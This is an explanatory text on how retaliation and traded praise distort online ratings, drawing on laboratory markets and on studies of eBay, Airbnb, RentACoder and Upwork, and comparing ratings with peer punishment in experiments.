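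Buyers and sellers gave each other bad ratings in only about 1 percent of the sales in which both sides rated. Yet two thirds of rated eBay users had a perfect record, while one estimate cited by Bolton and colleagues is that 21 percent of sales left buyers at least mildly dissatisfied. That estimate depends on assumptions about why people don't leave ratings, but the gap between ratings and satisfaction is wide. As in the laboratory, fear of retaliation probably did more damage than retaliation itself.

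Revenge also had a strategic use on eBay, unlike in the York experiment, where labels changed every round. An eBay seller kept the same name, so future buyers could see from the record how that seller treated critics. Sellers could also bargain, because eBay would withdraw ratings if both traders agreed. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, tested such a withdrawal option in laboratory markets. The option was meant to settle disputes, but traders used their ratings more strategically and became less trusting and less trustworthy.

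### A redesigned market in the laboratory

Bolton and colleagues advised eBay on two ways to stop retaliation. One was to hide ratings until both sides had rated. The other was to keep the existing ratings and add a separate one that only buyers could give and that sellers could not answer.

In 2007 they tested both with 192 students in Cologne over 60 rounds. In each round, three buyers bid for an item, and the seller saw the price before choosing a quality from 0 to 100 percent. Full quality cost the seller 100 units. If a buyer valued the item at 200 units and paid 150, the buyer and seller each gained 50 units at full quality. If the seller delivered nothing, the seller gained 150 and the buyer lost 150.

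Everyone played both buyer and seller at different times, so a bad rating received as a buyer could hurt later sales. Buyers could not cheat because the computer collected the payment automatically, so a seller had no honest reason to give a negative rating. Leaving a rating cost 1 unit.

| Rating system | Buyers who rated | Sellers who rated | Total gains from trade, compared with open ratings |
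|---|---|---|---|
| Open ratings | 80% | 60% | – |
| Hidden until both have rated | 68% | 34% | 16% higher (p = 0.32) |
| Open ratings plus a buyers-only rating | 77% | 57% | 27% higher (p = 0.027) |

Buyers judged middling quality more harshly under both new systems, so a good record became more informative. A seller with a score of 10 (ten more positive ratings than negative ones) had about a 50 percent chance of delivering high quality under open ratings and about 80 percent under either new system.

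The experiment had only eight independent groups per system, too few to show that the buyers-only rating works better than hidden ratings. The buyers-only rating also used a five-point scale instead of a three-point one. When Bolton and colleagues converted it to three points, they found that the finer scale and the protection from retaliation each made ratings more informative.

Hiding ratings had a clearer effect on how many people rated. It nearly halved the share of sellers who left ratings, because sellers could no longer return a good rating they had seen. When the freelance programming site RentACoder began to hide ratings in 2005, programmers also received fewer ratings, and the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21.

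### One-sided ratings on eBay

eBay chose the buyers-only rating. From spring 2007, buyers could give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. Sellers saw only averages, and only after ten ratings, so they could not tell who had given what.

Some buyers used star ratings to make complaints they would not make publicly. About 15 percent of those who gave the lowest average star rating still publicly rated the sale as positive, as did about 30 percent of those who averaged two stars. Sellers rarely retaliated against these buyers, giving them a negative rating 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 46.8 percent for buyers who gave the lowest stars and a negative public rating.

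The old public ratings still allowed retaliation. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, found that when a buyer rated first and left a negative or neutral rating, electronics sellers gave a negative or neutral rating in return 37 percent of the time, compared with 0.04 percent after a positive rating. In January 2008, eBay announced that buyers were "more afraid than ever to leave honest, accurate feedback", and from that May, sellers could leave only a positive rating or none.

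Two teams studied what happened next.

| | Hui and colleagues | Klein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | All eBay electronics sales, July 2007 to July 2009 | Monthly profiles of about 15,000 users in five product categories |
| Buyers' experience | Negative ratings fell 50%, low star ratings 19% and disputes 17% | Average stars rose by 0.058 from about 4.71 |
| Sellers | Low-quality sellers left or sold less | No increase in sellers leaving |
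| Main reason for the improvement | Bad sellers lost business (49–77% of the effect) | Sellers behaved better |

Klein and colleagues found that once buyers could complain more safely, negative ratings rose at first and then fell. They attribute the rise to sales made before the change. The later fall suggests that sellers who could no longer threaten buyers had to treat them better or lose business. Disputes, which are complaints that buyers take to eBay, also fell, so more generous ratings probably do not explain all of the improvement.

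The rise of 0.058 stars equals about 30 percent of the standard deviation between sellers, because nearly all sellers scored between 4.3 and 4.9. Sellers who had scored below 4.75 gained 0.090 stars, and the rest gained 0.032.

The two teams tracked different sellers, which partly explains why they disagree about sellers leaving. Hui and colleagues point out that Klein's team began tracking its sellers a year before the change, and sellers who have lasted that long seldom quit. They also count sellers whose sales only shrank, since many who stop selling as a business still sell an occasional used phone. When they applied their method to the data from Klein's team, they still attributed 48 to 58 percent of the improvement to bad sellers losing business. That makes their account more convincing, although their split of the improvement rests on a simple calculation.

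eBay changed the rule for everybody at once, so neither team had a group of sellers who could still retaliate. Klein and colleagues found almost no upward trend in star ratings before the change and a rapid rise after it, which makes coincidence less likely.

### Hidden reviews on Airbnb

Airbnb tested a remedy for retaliation in a randomised experiment in May and June 2014. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) analyses the results. In the control group, each review appeared as soon as the guest or host submitted it. In the treatment group, reviews stayed hidden until both had submitted a review or until two weeks had passed since checkout.

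| Effect of hiding reviews | Guests | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews written | +2% | +10% |
| Reviews with negative text, for the same number of stays | +12% | +17% |
| Reviews within a day of the other side's review | +39% | +74% |
| Share of reviews with top marks in every category | 48% to 47% | 82% to 81% |

The first two rows come from a summary in Holtz and Fradkin's *Tit for Tat?* (2020). All increases are relative to the control group. Hosts review guests after about four in five stays, so a 10 percent rise means seven or eight more reviews per hundred stays. For guests, the increase is one or two reviews per hundred stays.

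People reviewed more when reviews were hidden, the opposite of what happened on RentACoder and in the Cologne laboratory. Fradkin and colleagues think reviewers wanted to know what the other side had written and could find out sooner by writing their own. *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*, by Mantica, reports that the time between the two reviews was 35 percent shorter. A marketplace can thus motivate reviews with curiosity instead of the prospect of a returned favour, though giving a peer reward reveals nothing similar.

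The average rating from guests fell by only 0.25 percent, about a hundredth of a star, and the share of five-star ratings fell from 74 to 73 percent. These changes were small partly because retaliation and returned praise both declined, with opposite effects on ratings. One-star ratings from guests fell by 31 percent, which suggests that guests had used some of them to retaliate against hosts, while other guests became less generous.

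Fradkin and colleagues found no sign that the new system steered guests away from worse hosts. Mantica suggests ratings changed too little to affect their choices. Another possible reason is that hiding a review only delays when the host reads it. The text then stays on the site under the guest's name, whereas nobody could trace eBay's stars to a buyer. A guest who dislikes conflict therefore still has a reason to be polite.

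### Exchanged praise and rising ratings

Buyers and sellers can also trade praise. eBay sellers often told buyers that they had left a positive rating and would like one back, or that they would leave one once the buyer had. Bolton and colleagues see some benefit in this, because it leads people to record satisfactory sales. But a buyer who returns a good rating out of politeness tells later buyers very little. Similarly, laboratory players who traded rewards with a partner did little for the group.

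The Airbnb experiment suggests that returned praise accounts for only a small part of the high ratings, because hiding the reviews cut five-star ratings by about one percentage point.

Unhappy customers also tend to stay silent. In a second experiment, Airbnb offered guests who had not yet written a review a $25 coupon for writing one. They wrote 70 percent more reviews than similar guests without the offer, and their share of five-star reviews was eight percentage points lower. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) found that this extra information did not improve the market either.

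Ratings can also climb over time. On Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers, they rose steadily from 2005 to 2014, when 80.7 percent were between 4.75 and 5 stars. Hui and colleagues cite research on the same site concluding that better work could not explain the rise. Holtz and Fradkin describe a self-reinforcing process in which clients feel bad about giving low ratings because they know freelancers lose work as a result. As low ratings become rarer, a rating that used to be acceptable starts to look bad, and clients become reluctant to give that one too.

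Private feedback on Upwork, which did not affect freelancers' prospects in the same way, did not rise as public ratings did. Clients therefore inflated their public ratings at least partly to avoid hurting freelancers' prospects, which they could do without hoping for a favour in return. Holtz and Fradkin suggest that sites rely more on private feedback or show how a rating compares with other people's. Either change would help readers tell good workers from average ones, which high ratings cannot do when nearly everyone receives them.

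### How ratings differ from peer rewards and punishments

The marketplace evidence is strongest on the effects of retaliation, which laboratory experiments with a few groups struggle to settle. People criticise less when those they criticise can identify and hurt them. When the people being criticised lose that power, they treat those they deal with better.

The comparison with laboratory punishment is weaker in other respects. Leaving a rating takes a few clicks, while laboratory players pay for each punishment. Because ratings mostly help strangers, raters still have a reason to leave the work to others, but a much smaller one. A bad rating also harms a seller by sending customers elsewhere, so other sellers gain most of the lost business, whereas a laboratory punishment destroys money.

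Most trades are one-off, so a buyer and a seller have little chance to develop a habit of rewarding each other or to carry on a feud. Marketplaces with ratings are closer to helping games than to games played in fixed groups. They also have no shared pool. A seller who ships a broken phone cheats one buyer, and the public good is the record of ratings.

Finally, a company sets the marketplace's rules. eBay could stop sellers from leaving negative ratings because each sale has a clear buyer and seller, and the buyer takes most of the risk. Among colleagues on a shared project, anyone might free-ride or criticize others, so nobody could decide in advance who should lose the right to punish. Hiding criticism until everyone has submitted theirs would be easier to copy, for example in a yearly review, but people in a small team may guess who wrote what.
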